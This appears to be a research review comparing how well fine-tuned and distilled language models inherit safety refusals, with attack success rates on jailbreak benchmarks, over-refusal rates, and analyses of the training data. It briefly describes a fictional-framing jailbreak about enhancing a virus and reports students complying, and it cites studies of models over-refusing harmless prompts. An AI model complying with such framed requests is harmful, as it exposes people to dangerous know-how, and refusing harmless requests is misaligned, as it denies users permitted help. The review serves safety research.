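In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite each question as an instruction and write a safe response, usually a refusal. After reviewing the responses by hand, they mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these demonstrations into 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained three base models on the mixture: LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B.

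Without the safety demonstrations, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 100 demonstrations reduced harm, and adding 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially, according to a classifier trained on human ratings. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.2% with no safety data and 77.1% with 2,000 demonstrations. But with 2,000 demonstrations, it also responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest.

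Students trained on harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied with harmful instructions more often than students trained on instructions, such as a request for a step-by-step guide to breaking in. Refusals therefore carried over only partly when the grammar changed slightly. Bianchi and colleagues tested direct requests but not jailbreaks, though they expected experts to find some.

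In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5B to 13B parameters on ChatGPT's responses from tens of thousands of already public exchanges, without selecting for refusals. They then tested the students on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that often lead models to produce toxic text. The students produced less toxic text as their training data increased, and they learned to decline in much the same way as ChatGPT.

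Gudibande and colleagues see this as part of a general finding that students copy a teacher's style much more easily than its knowledge. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained student 81% of the time. The 13B student's accuracy on factual questions, however, fell from 20% to 15%. A refusal is partly style, so it is among the easier things to copy. But low toxicity is a weak measure of safety, because a model can explain how to poison someone in polite language.

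### Teaching refusals through a written policy

Pathmanathan and Huang made the widest comparison of teachers and students so far. They used deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which a model learns to reason about a safety policy before it answers. In OpenAI's version the model learns from its own reasoning, but they took the reasoning from other models. Their policy on self-harm, for example, requires the model to refuse to give instructions, respond with compassion and suggest a helpline. The teacher had to cite the relevant parts of the policy and then decide whether to refuse, comply or give a safe alternative. The student trained on the teacher's reasoning and final answer, without the policy.

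Six of the seven teachers were Qwen or Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on text from R1. The seventh was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Qwen's own developers. The six students were all instruction-tuned, and most already refused the majority of harmful requests. The table shows each student's attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, with an average for each teacher in the last column.

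| Teacher | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 1B | Gemma 1B | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (before training) | 48.1 | 51.1 | 24.8 | 35.4 | 18.7 | not given | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14.4 | 26.4 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 18.2 | 20.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16.4 | 21.9 | 22.4 | 17.8 | 21.4 | 24.3 | 20.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 11.6 | 26.5 | 25.0 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 41.0 | 20.8 |
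| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14.0 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 15.4 | 44.1 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15.4 | 24.0 | 35.5 | 21.0 | 25.6 | 27.2 | 24.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 13.7 | 18.8 | 28.6 | 19.3 | 47.3 | 20.3 | 24.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 37.6 | 67.3 | 35.5 | 54.2 | 20.4 | 44.3 | 43.2 |

Most students became safer. Pathmanathan and Huang also tested them on DAN and StrongREJECT, which makes 105 comparisons for the five students whose starting attack success rate (ASR) is known. ASR fell in 78 comparisons and rose in 27. All but four of the rises involved the Llama student or QwQ as the teacher.

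Safer teachers did not reliably produce safer students. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses on the training prompts, but their students were, if anything, slightly less safe on WildJailbreak. QwQ's students were the least safe on average. Its two smallest Qwen students also solved only 4% and 6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, which suggests that the training had damaged their general abilities. Such damage can't fully explain the lack of safety, because QwQ's 14B student still solved 68% of the problems but gave harmful answers to more than half of the jailbreaks.

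Choosing a teacher by ASR alone would have been a mistake. The 1.5B teacher had the safest students on average, but training on its reasoning traces cut the 14B student's general performance by 48% to 57%. That student scored 44% on GSM8K and 27% on a selection of MMLU questions, where guessing would give 25%. When trained on the 32B DeepSeek teacher's traces instead, the 14B student scored 87% and 75%, and its ASR on WildJailbreak was slightly lower.

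Shared ancestry didn't predict the results either. The 14B Qwen student and the 14B DeepSeek teacher descend from the same pretrained model, yet the student became safer with the 8B Llama teacher than with the DeepSeek teacher. The Llama student was safest with one Llama teacher and least safe with the other. Gemma, which wasn't from the same family as any of the teachers, had an ASR of 18% to 44%, depending on the teacher.

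This is weaker evidence about families than it seems, because six of the teachers learned to reason from the same model, R1. A Llama teacher and a Qwen teacher that both imitate R1 may write more alike than two separately trained models from one family. Only QwQ didn't learn from R1, and one teacher isn't enough to tell whether that was why its students did badly.

Pathmanathan and Huang also trained some students with reinforcement learning, using Llama Guard to score their responses. The choice of teacher still mattered, and the extra training sometimes made students more vulnerable to attacks. With the 8B Llama model as teacher, the 1.5B Qwen student's ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 26.5% to 10.2%, but the Llama student's rose from 11.0% to 34.1%.

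The policy-based training gave some protection against an adaptive attack, in which another language model rewrites a harmful request up to eight times in response to the student's refusals. The attack's success rate fell from 68% to 18% against the 7B Qwen student and from 88% to 68% against the Llama student. In this test, the Llama student's teacher was the 8B Llama model, the teacher that had worked best for it.

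### Why trained students still give unsafe answers

One of the jailbreaks asks for help with a novel in which a scientist makes a virus like the one behind Covid-19 more deadly. The 1.5B Qwen student, trained by the 8B Llama teacher, declined in one sample. In another, it reasoned from a policy, as it had learned to, but picked the wrong one. It reasoned at length about the policy on harassment and hate, found nothing hateful in the request and decided to comply.

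Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt and found that many of the prompts that drew a harmful first answer drew safe answers more than half the time. The students could often respond safely but did so inconsistently. The researchers suspected that the unsafe responses were left over from the student's behaviour before training, and they used KL divergence to check. For a prompt and response with $L$ tokens in total, they calculated

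$$\overline{D}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid t_1,\dots,t_{l-1})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid t_1,\dots,t_{l-1})\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the trained student, $\pi_0$ is the same student before training, and $t_1,\dots,t_{l-1}$ are the tokens before position $l$. Both models read the same text, and at each position the formula compares their probabilities for the next token. A low average means that training has barely changed what the student predicts in that text.

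Unsafe responses had lower averages than safe ones. This is consistent with the student reverting to its old behaviour when it complies, but the training data could also explain it. The data contained only responses that had passed the safety filter, so training would have changed the student's predictions most on similar text. Any text unlike the training data would tend to have a low average, regardless of its source.

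The published curves, which are for the 0.5B Qwen student on DAN, also overlap considerably. Using the average to pick the best of eight responses lowered ASR by 17% to 32% relative to a single response. After reinforcement learning, the same procedure raised ASR on two of the three tests. A related method, which picks the response whose internal activations least resemble the original student's, worked better, lowering ASR by 28% to 35% before reinforcement learning.

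### A safe teacher with less safe students

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to make models safer in languages other than English. The teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, answered about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages, taken from the XSafety collection. The students were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B. OpenAI doesn't reveal o1-mini's reasoning, so the students were trained only on its final answers, which the researchers didn't filter for safety beforehand.

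The students were tested on MultiJail, which has 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the prompts. Every student gave unsafe answers more often after training than before, even though the teacher was safer than all of them. The table shows the percentage of prompts that drew unsafe answers. The last column is for students trained only on the teacher's plainest refusals.

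| Student | Before training | All teacher responses | Simple refusals only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The rise of 16.6 percentage points in Gemma's unsafe rate comes from the worst of five training runs. The average rate over the five was 19.7%, a rise of 14.7 points, so the damage was real but slightly smaller than the worst run suggests. Qwen's smaller rise also persisted over five runs. Llama's rise was not statistically significant, and its unsafe rate fell in three of its four runs. In those three runs it also gave fewer safe answers, because more of its answers were incoherent or irrelevant.

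Zhang and colleagues also trained all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA, and its unsafe rate still rose to 19.8%. The unsafe rate rose in larger students too, by 8.4 points for Llama-2-13B, 6.8 points for Gemma-3-12B and 0.9 points for Qwen3-14B.

The results varied by language. Gemma's rate rose by 14.0 points in the languages with the most training text available (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), by 18.6 in Arabic, Korean and Thai, and by 18.1 in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Qwen's rate rose mainly in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, by 6.1 points. Llama became two or three points safer in each of Chinese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese.

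The training data contained no Swahili or Javanese, and the students' command of these languages affected the results. Before training, 87% of Qwen's answers in Swahili were invalid, so many were harmless only because they made no sense. Training made Qwen more fluent, and its unsafe answers increased as its invalid ones decreased. Llama's invalid answers in Javanese fell by half, but the coherent answers that replaced them were mostly safe. A developer who looked only at the unsafe rate would miss that an increase can come partly from a gain in ability.

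### Boundary refusals

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the damage to "boundary refusals", responses that are technically safe but close to harmful ones, usually because they discuss a sensitive subject in depth. Asked whether Hitler had any good ideas, o1-mini mentioned motorways and employment but said they were inseparable from his crimes. A Gemma model trained on o1-mini's responses was also willing to discuss the subject but took less care, listing several of his ideas and describing how they had appealed to Germans.

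Another language model, Gemma-3-12B, classified 57.2% of the teacher's responses as simple refusals, 33.1% as boundary refusals and 9.7% as neither. The third category was also meant to cover irrelevant responses and any that complied with the harmful request.

When the researchers trained new students only on the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than before training, and Qwen came within a percentage point of its teacher. Gemma still became less safe, though its unsafe rate rose less than half as much. The researchers give these results only by student, so it isn't clear which languages benefited.

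The experiment doesn't show that boundary refusals were the cause. Training on simple refusals alone also removed the 9.7% of responses that fitted neither label, which may have included harmful answers. It also cut the data by more than two-fifths, and fewer updates might have done less damage regardless of content. Removing only the responses with neither label, and separately removing a random two-fifths of the data, would help tell these explanations apart.

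The experiment also doesn't show that simple refusals are better training data overall. It tested the students on harmful prompts and mathematics problems, but not on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, which Bianchi and colleagues' students began to refuse after seeing too many refusals in training. Boundary responses carry risks, but unlike simple refusals, they demonstrate how to discuss a sensitive subject responsibly.

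Zhang and colleagues suggest two further causes, that students magnify small weaknesses in the teacher and that they forget earlier training. They didn't test the first directly. Their evidence for the second is that the students scored lower in mathematics. But the Llama student trained on simple refusals scored just as low and still became much safer, so whatever lowered its scores did not by itself make it unsafe.

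Reasoning traces can contain a similar problem. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that students trained on safe responses from DeepSeek-R1 still gave harmful answers. The researchers found five risky patterns in the teacher's reasoning. In some traces, R1 never recognised that the request was harmful, and in others it recognised the harm but went into problematic detail anyway. A filter that checks only the final answer would accept all of these traces. Removing every trace with a risky pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data, so the researchers recommend addressing the patterns while the teacher generates its responses.

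### Demonstrations without refusals

A student can also lose its refusals by training on harmless material. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, collected 25,000 answers to ordinary medical questions from Meditron-7B, a medical model based on Llama 2, and trained Llama 3 8B on them for about $12. On 50 harmful medical prompts, the student gave unsafe answers to 86%, compared with 66% for its teacher and 46% for Llama 3 8B before this training.

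Jahan and Sun describe this as a failure to inherit the teacher's safety, but there was little to inherit, because the teacher was less safe than the student had been at the start and the training data contained no deliberate examples of refusal. The experiment does show that a student can end up less safe than both its teacher and the student before training. With 50 prompts, the standard errors are five to seven percentage points, so the rise from 46% is well established, but the gap between student and teacher is less certain.

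In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions with reference answers written by people. Some of these students had no teacher, which makes them a useful control. Training without a teacher raised Gemma-2-2B's ASR on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, from 16.0% to 53.2%. When the student also learned from the probabilities of a larger Gemma model, its ASR rose to 51.4%, so the teacher was not responsible for the increase.

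This is the same Gemma student that did so badly in the multilingual experiment. Almost any fine-tuning might have caused some of its losses there, so o1-mini and its boundary refusals may not be responsible for them. Zhang and colleagues had no comparison of this kind.

The format of the training data also made a large difference. Chat models normally receive text with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. When Budathoki and colleagues left these markers out during training but restored them for the test, Gemma's ASR rose only to 28.7%. Training with the markers raised ASR less in Llama and Qwen, by 2.0 and 5.4 points, and training without them did not raise Qwen's at all. Two experiments with the same teacher and student could therefore reach different conclusions because they format the training data differently.

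### The student's safety before training

Differences in how safe the student was to begin with may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Bianchi and colleagues' raw models complied with nearly everything, so almost any refusals would have improved them. Among Pathmanathan and Huang's students, the 0.5B Qwen model had one of the highest starting rates on WildJailbreak and became safer with all seven teachers, while the Llama model had the lowest starting rate and became less safe with six of them.

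The multilingual results are similar. Of the six students, including the larger ones, the three that began with an unsafe rate of 5% or less lost between 6.8 and 16.6 points, while the three that began above 5% lost between 0.9 and 2.6. One explanation is that training replaces part of the student's way of handling harmful requests with an imperfect copy of the teacher's. The copy is an improvement if the student's own way was poor. But if the student's developers had already trained it carefully, the copy may be worse than what it replaces, even when the teacher's way is better.

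Model family could instead explain the large losses, since two of the three students that had them were Gemma models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Gemma's architecture makes its refusals fragile. Budathoki and colleagues' results are mixed. On SORRY-Bench, Gemma was the safest of their students at the start and lost the most. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, it was again the safest at the start, but training on the reference answers raised its ASR by only 1.7 points, compared with 10.3 for Llama and 14.3 for Qwen.

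A direct test would give copies of one pretrained model different amounts of safety training, then train every copy on the same refusals from another model family. Without such a test, developers should be more cautious about using another family's refusals when the student already refuses well, and should measure the student's safety before and after training on them.

### Judges, small students and differences between teachers

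Automated judges are accurate enough to detect the largest effects in these experiments but not all of the smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human judges on 300 responses. GPT-4o labelled 150 of them unsafe and the humans labelled 136, a difference of nearly five percentage points. That difference is too small to explain Gemma's decline. Qwen's rise of 2.6 points is smaller than the difference between judges, but the same judge scored Qwen before and after training, which should cancel some of the error.

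Comparing a student before and after training may not cancel all of a judge's bias, because training changes how the student writes and a judge may be stricter with one style than another. For example, a student that learns to discuss sensitive subjects at length will produce more of the borderline answers on which judges are likely to disagree. Similar totals can also hide disagreements about individual answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o differed by only about two percentage points in the share of Llama's responses they labelled unsafe, but they may have flagged different responses.

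Bianchi and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation service to judge students trained on OpenAI's text. They acknowledged that this could bias the results and also compared responses by hand. Pathmanathan and Huang's judge, Llama Guard, had also filtered their training data.

The students in these experiments all had 14 billion weights or fewer, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The results give conflicting evidence about what would happen with larger students. Among Zhang and colleagues' students, the larger Gemma and Qwen models lost less than the smaller ones, but Llama-2-13B lost more than the newer 8B Llama. In Pathmanathan and Huang's experiment, the 14B student became safer on WildJailbreak with six of the seven teachers, while the 7B student did so with only two.

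With 2,000 prompts and an ASR of 25%, the standard error is about one point, so the 7B Qwen student's change from 24.8% to 25.0% with the 8B Llama teacher is within sampling error. The Llama student's range of 11% to 47% is far too wide to be explained by sampling error. Results can also vary between training runs. Zhang and colleagues' five Gemma runs ranged from 18.8% to 21.6%, while Pathmanathan and Huang report one result for each teacher-student pair.

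Changing the teacher also changes several other things. The filter accepts more of a safer teacher's responses, so the student trains on more examples and harder prompts. Teachers also differ in how long they reason, how they phrase refusals and how often they make mistakes. These experiments can therefore show that a particular set of demonstrations made a particular student safer or less safe, but not whether the effect was due to using a teacher from another model family. To test that, researchers would have to hold the prompts and the number of examples fixed and train a second copy of the student on safe responses that the student had written itself.

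## Refusals: the student's own data against another model's

Several groups have trained copies of the same student on the same prompts, varying which model wrote the responses. In most of these experiments, the student became safer when trained on its own responses than on another model's. But the student's own responses often came with other advantages, such as an instruction to refuse or more examples, and accounting for these shrinks the gap. In some cases, the other model's data worked better.

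### How a student writes its own refusals

ThinkSafe, a method from Lee and colleagues, relies on the student being able to recognise harm in some requests that it doesn't refuse. The researchers put an instruction to refuse before each harmful prompt, and the student writes a reasoning trace about what is wrong with the request and then declines. They then remove the instruction and train the student to give the same response to the prompt alone.

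Llama Guard then filters the responses, but most pass because of the instruction. It rejected 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's responses to harmful prompts and 4.84% of Qwen3-0.6B's. The highest rejection rate was 12.86%, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B.

The main measure in these experiments is a safety average, the mean of four percentages for which lower is better: the attack success rates on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and the over-refusal rate on XSTest. When the researchers filtered with a different classifier, WildGuard, Qwen3-8B's safety average after training was 5.05 instead of 4.50. Llama Guard still judged the harmful answers, so the result doesn't depend on using the same classifier for filtering and judging.

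On Qwen3-0.6B, putting the instruction after the prompt worked about as well, but rewording it to ask the student to evaluate the risks or examine the user's intent led to less safe students. Removing the reasoning from the refusals made training less effective for some students. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B had a safety average, where lower is safer, of 43.7 before training, 29.5 after training on its full responses and 44.4 after training on its refusals alone. Qwen3-0.6B did slightly better without the reasoning, scoring 27.0 compared with 29.6.

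### Comparison with data from larger teachers

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with three methods that use a larger model's responses. SafeChain consists of 40,000 examples with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which has 685 billion weights. STAR-1 has 1,000 examples, selected from a larger teacher's reasoning about written safety policies. SafeKey uses the STAR-1 examples and adds a training component that strengthens safety signals inside the student. The table shows each student's safety average.

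| Student | Before training | SafeChain | STAR-1 | SafeKey | Own data (ThinkSafe) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.22 | 45.27 | 41.92 | 45.25 | 29.65 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.27 | 37.58 | 25.61 | 30.68 | 17.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58 | 31.64 | 20.36 | 17.33 | 5.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57 | 29.44 | 15.44 | 17.33 | 4.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.24 | 45.83 | 47.66 | 45.80 | 42.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.73 | 37.97 | 38.02 | 33.04 | 29.46 |
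| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.11 | 33.73 | 13.59 | 20.85 | 19.09 |

Six of the seven students got their best result from their own data. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which did better with STAR-1. The safety average understates STAR-1's lead because it includes XSTest's harmless prompts, of which this student refused 12.0% with STAR-1 and 1.6% with its own data (ThinkSafe). On the three harmful sets alone, its average ASR was 14.1% with STAR-1 and 24.9% with ThinkSafe. The student could refuse when told to, since Llama Guard rejected only 0.48% of its responses to harmful prompts. STAR-1's reasoning about policies may have taught the student something its own reasoning lacked, but the experiment doesn't show what.

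SafeChain made three of the four Qwen3 students less safe and all three DeepSeek students safer. One explanation is that the DeepSeek students had already learned to reason from R1, so R1's responses suited them. Another is that the students copied R1's imperfect refusal habits. The scores of all seven students fit this second explanation, as they ranged from 20 to 50 before training on SafeChain and from 29 to 46 afterward. Two larger students also fit it. Qwen3-14B went from 17.4 to 33.1 and Qwen3-32B from 19.7 to 31.7, whereas training on their own data brought them to 3.0 and 5.6.

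STAR-1 and SafeKey improved every student in the table, so data from another model can teach refusals. This holds even when the data is unlike the student's own output. STAR-1's responses had a much higher perplexity for Qwen3-1.7B than the student's own responses, yet STAR-1 improved that student's safety average by almost ten points.

### How much of the advantage comes from the author

STAR-1 has 1,000 examples, while ThinkSafe used the whole SafeChain prompt set. Such a difference can have a large effect. Lee and colleagues also tested SafePath, which trains a student to begin its reasoning with a fixed sentence about thinking of safety first. Qwen3-8B scored 20.7 when trained on SafePath's usual 400 examples and 11.5 when SafePath used ThinkSafe's prompts, which closed more than half of the gap to ThinkSafe's 4.5. They did not rerun STAR-1 with ThinkSafe's prompts.

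SafeChain is a fairer comparison because ThinkSafe used SafeChain's prompts and the same number of passes through the data. However, ThinkSafe added the instruction to refuse, and it kept any response that passed the filter, whereas SafeChain keeps a prompt only if five responses in a row are safe. A control experiment helps separate these differences from the effect of which model wrote the responses. The researchers had Qwen3-8B answer the SafeChain prompts without the instruction and applied the five-response rule. The student's safety average was then 21.3.

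When R1 wrote the responses, the same procedure led to 29.4. Changing the model that wrote them therefore accounts for about 8 of the 25 points between SafeChain and ThinkSafe, and the instruction and the looser filter account for the other 17. This division is rough, since R1 and Qwen3-8B would not have passed the five-response rule on exactly the same prompts, and it comes from one student. It still suggests that most of ThinkSafe's advantage over SafeChain comes from the instruction and filter.

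The control also left Qwen3-8B slightly less safe than before training, when it scored 19.6. A short calculation shows why a student might learn so little from its own unaided responses. Training changes the weights in the direction that makes the demonstrations more probable. If the student samples demonstrations $y$ from its own distribution $p_\theta$, the average direction at the start of training is

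$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y)=0$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the rate of change with respect to the weights. The sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the pushes towards different responses cancel out. (In practice the researchers sampled in a way that favours likely responses, which makes the cancellation inexact.)

Filtering gives the student something to learn. If a response passes with probability $\alpha$ and the student trains only on responses that pass, the average update direction becomes $\nabla_\theta \log \alpha$, which raises $\alpha$. But the five-response rule mostly keeps prompts for which $\alpha$ is already close to 1, so $\alpha$ can rise little further. The instruction to refuse avoids this problem by changing the distribution the demonstrations come from, so the student can learn to refuse prompts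 it would almost always have answered.

### Exchanging data between two students

In the cleanest test of whether it matters which model writes the training data, Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B the same ThinkSafe instruction, then trained each model on the other's responses. The DeepSeek model's safety average improved by 14.3 points, from 50.2 to about 36 (lower is safer). That was about six points better than the 42.2 it reached when trained on its own responses. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the DeepSeek model's responses, lost 22.6 points from its average reasoning score.

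A larger pair gave a similar result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B had a safety gain of 25.3% after training on Qwen3-8B's responses. If that figure is in percentage points, as in the smaller exchange, the student's safety average fell to about 18, compared with 29.5 after training on its own data.

In both pairs, the Qwen3 model was much safer than the other model before training. A student that reasons poorly about harm will write demonstrations with the same weakness, and a filter can only remove the worst of them. Demonstrations from a safer model may therefore be worth some mismatch with the student, at least if the developer cares more about refusals than about reasoning. The evidence doesn't extend to distant model families, because both DeepSeek students also descend from Qwen models.

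Lee and colleagues also generated data with larger models from the student's own product line, again instructing them to refuse, and found no consistent benefit. However, they scored these students by the ratio of reasoning gained to safety gained, so a student could become much safer and still score badly if it lost some reasoning ability.

### Claude's data against a base model's own

*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a student's own data with data from Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model far stronger than any of the students. The students were base models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model continues to predict ordinary text, here about 200 million tokens.

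The researchers started with about 185,000 prompts, of which 77% were harmless. Claude and the students received the same instructions. For each prompt, they wrote a short document under seven headings, including the user's task, the relevant facts and the possible consequences of answering, followed by a reasoning trace and an answer. Qwen3-32B graded the results, and the researchers kept the best candidate that passed. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) on seven sets of harmful requests, directly after mid-training and again after fine-tuning on an equal mixture of safety and general examples. The researchers tested the Llama students only before fine-tuning.

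| Student | Before mid-training | Own data | Claude's data | Own data, then fine-tuning | Claude's data, then fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 31.3 | 10.1 | 14.4 | | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.4 | 5.9 | 8.4 | | |

The student's own data did better than Claude's in seven of the eight comparisons, but by no more than 4.3 points. Mid-training on Claude's data lowered ASR by between 17 and 33 points, so which model wrote the data mattered much less than the training itself. Claude's data did better only on Qwen3-8B, by 0.9 points, which is small enough to be sampling error. Qwen3-32B graded the candidates and might have favoured text by other Qwen models, but that wouldn't explain why the Llama students also did better with their own data.

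These students had more help than ThinkSafe's. Each prompt came with a safe-or-unsafe label, relevant facts and a reference answer. In a published example about food waste, the student's document and Claude's contain almost the same paragraph of facts, so the comparison is mostly about reasoning and phrasing. The student's documents were also not always more accurate than Claude's. In another published example, which responds to the plain question "How do I give someone bruises?", the student's document wrongly describes the question as a fictional scenario meant to get around a refusal, a mistake Claude's document doesn't make.

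Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the original Qwen3 base models without mid-training, using about 10,000 examples with reasoning written by either the student or Claude. The results, again measured by average ASR, varied much more.

| Student | Safety examples only: own / Claude's | Equal mixture: own / Claude's | General examples only: own / Claude's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.7 / 8.0 | 17.2 / 17.2 | 26.3 / 37.3 |
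| Qwen3-4B | 9.9 / 26.8 | 10.8 / 22.8 | 13.6 / 29.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.2 / 7.0 | 12.6 / 10.5 | 11.6 / 20.4 |

When the training data included safety examples, Claude's data did better in three of the six comparisons, the student's own data did better in two, and one was a tie. The advantage of Claude's data was largest for the smallest student, whose own reasoning was presumably the weakest. Oddly, training Qwen3-4B on only Claude's safety examples left its ASR at 26.8%, higher than training it on the mixture did. The researchers give one figure for each combination, so an unlucky training run may be responsible.

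With general examples only, the student's own data did better in all three comparisons, by 9 to 16 points. It also did consistently better once the students had learned to refuse. After mid-training on their own data, the three students' ASR, averaged over the three mixtures, was 9.2%, 5.9% and 3.9% when they wrote the fine-tuning examples themselves, and 11.9%, 9.4% and 6.7% when Claude wrote them.

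### Harmless data and the refusals a student already has

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the damage harmless training data can do to a student's refusals depends on who wrote the answers. After safety-related questions were removed, they took 14,624 questions from each of two public collections, Dolly and Alpaca. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on the original answers and, separately, on its own answers to the same questions. They repeated each run with five random seeds and measured how many of SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests the student fulfilled.

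In both collections, training on the student's own answers harmed its safety far less than training on the original answers. After one pass through its own Dolly answers, the student was slightly safer than before training, though further passes left it slightly less safe. The original answers substantially raised the share of harmful requests it fulfilled, to between 73% and 82% after four passes through Dolly, depending on the seed. The difference in safety between the two sources of answers was much larger than the variation between seeds.

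Fraser and colleagues describe the original answers as human-written. That is true of Dolly, but an OpenAI model wrote the Alpaca answers, so the Alpaca half of the experiment compares a student's answers with another model's. Fraser and colleagues conclude that new content or formatting causes most of the damage and the mechanics of fine-tuning little of it. The calculation above suggests that this is because a student's own answers hardly push its weights in any direction, so its refusals survive along with the rest of its behaviour. Those answers can preserve refusals, but they can't be expected to add any without an instruction or a filter.

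López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, found that using the student's own responses to harmless prompts similarly reduced over-refusal. They used ThinkSafe's method to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda aimed at a particular group. They added about 5,000 harmless prompts from SafeChain, with either SafeChain's original responses or the student's own. After four passes through the data, the student trained with SafeChain's responses refused 15.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while the one trained with its own refused 5.2%. In a second version, the rates were 25.2% and 4.4%. The students trained with their own responses gave modestly more unsafe answers.

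The student's responses had also passed a check by WildGuard, while SafeChain's had not, so the two sets differed in more than which model wrote them. On the harmless responses, the training loss used forward KL divergence to penalise any change from the student's original predictions, rather than teaching the student to imitate the responses. The responses only determined the text on which those predictions had to stay the same. Keeping the predictions fixed on R1's text may do little to protect the student's behaviour when it writes its own text.

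Some harmless examples seem to be necessary to limit over-refusal, whichever model writes the refusals. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on its own refusals of political requests, its average attack success rate on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. The content of the harmless examples matters too. Adding harmless counterparts of the political requests reduced refusals of similar harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

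The form of the refusals in the training data can also cause over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates safety responses into the statement of refusal ("I can't help with that") and the explanation. Students trained on explanations alone refused fewer harmless requests, with little loss of safety. Training on stock refusal statements appeared to make students more likely to react to superficial cues in the prompt. A comparison between the student's own refusals and another model's may therefore partly reflect how often each model uses a stock phrase.

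### Choosing between pairs of responses

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared authors in a different kind of training, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each prompt comes with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, and the student learns to prefer the first. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

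where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the student before this training, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The loss falls whenever the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, for whatever reason.

The researchers used 10,000 safety prompts and six student models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with about 7 to 8 billion weights. In one condition, the student wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model, which scores response quality, selected the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. In another, GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the student wrote every rejected one. GPT-4o also judged the trained students' answers to 100 harmful requests, and only answers with the highest harmfulness score counted towards the attack success rate (ASR).

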